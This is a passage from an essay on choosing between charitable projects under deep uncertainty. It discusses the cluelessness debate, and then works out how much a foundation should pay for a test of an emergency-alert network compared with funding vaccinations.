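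Chappell (2026) makes a more general reply in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*. He was responding to Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that we understand the total consequences of our actions so poorly that nobody can justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. Chappell thinks we can be more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. He also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects, though with many exceptions.

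One commenter asked Chappell to imagine an equally thoughtful person who believed that the survivors of a nuclear war would build a more peaceful world. The commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell, since neither he nor this person has a record of correct judgements about the very distant future. Chappell replied that we would have hardly any beliefs if we could hold only those we could prove to every sceptic.

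Chappell is probably right about nuclear war, but the case of the network is much less clear. Researchers could partly test his proposed link between visible and long-run effects by counting how many old programmes with recorded early benefits still looked beneficial decades later. The debate remains unresolved. In August 2026 a competition for the best criticism of cluelessness attracted 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, reported that the three judges, including Mogensen and DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds. The judges awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000.

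A foundation that accepts Chappell's reply should still be more cautious when it can easily see how a project might do harm. It can make the network safer, for instance by limiting who may send alerts, and try to learn more. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* suggests that basic learning should be justifiable even for people with very imprecise beliefs.

### When a test is worth its cost

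Learning more costs money and helps the foundation decide only if some possible result would change what it does. Suppose the staff see a 60% chance that officials would use the network for emergencies other than disease. The AI benefit is worth 60 units if they would and nothing if they wouldn't, so the staff value it at 36 units. That brings the network to 96, just short of the vaccinations' 100.

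If they could learn from a perfect test which is true, they would have a 60% chance of switching to a network worth 120 units, a gain of 20. The test would therefore be worth 12 units. At the vaccinations' rate of $100,000 per unit, they should pay up to $1.2 million for it.

The power-grid exercise is less reliable. On the staff's earlier figures, the network has a 66% chance of passing, and a pass would raise its value by 9.1 units, to about 109. That makes the exercise worth 0.66 × 9.1, or about 6 units, which is $600,000. But if the sceptic is right that the chance of a misleading pass is 60% instead of 30%, a pass would raise the network's value only to about 101.5, and the exercise would be worth just $120,000. If the exercise costs $300,000, the foundation should try to make it harder to pass by luck before running it.

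The exercise would not change the decision of a funder who took the original 500 units at face value. A failure would cut the AI benefit to about 147 units, but the network would still be worth more than the vaccinations, at 207 units to 100. Someone who gave the AI benefit no weight would choose the vaccinations even after a pass. GiveWell similarly complains that people who take high estimates literally see least reason to pay for sceptical research just when they value one option far above the others on thin evidence.

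Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if no current project to improve the far future beat bed nets, research could still be valuable because it might find one that did, provided that later governments and donors paid attention to the results. A funder who thinks this way may also be comparing the network with other work on the AI transition. If the alternative were an AI safety grant worth 400 units, failing the exercise would change the decision, because 207 is less than 400.

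The value of the exercise also depends on when its result arrives. If there is a 30% chance that the AI transition will be over before the foundation can use the result, the exercise is worth about 4 units instead of 6. If delaying the vaccinations for a year reduces their benefit by 5%, that is a loss of 5 units, nearly as much as the original 6. The foundation should therefore run the exercise before the first grant ends, so that the vaccinations aren't delayed. If it can't, it could renew the grant for a few months instead of several years.

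Greaves and MacAskill also suggest saving money until better opportunities appear. This may suit a fund that expects to last for centuries, but a foundation that expects transformative AI within five years might still be waiting when the most important decisions are made.

An individual worker can often run a quicker test. An epidemiologist who is considering a move into AI policy could spend two months helping to design the power-grid exercise and find out whether her knowledge of outbreaks is useful there. If the transition is five years away, that would take about 3% of the time before it. A two-year degree would take 40%, and she might not learn until the end that she should have stayed in epidemiology.

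A result that comes too late for one foundation may still help others. If five funders are considering similar networks and each would gain 6 units from the exercise, together they should be willing to pay up to $3 million for it. But if the result would come too late for all of them, the foundation should skip the exercise and use its current estimates. Those are 96 units for the network and 100 for the vaccinations, so it should fund the vaccinations.
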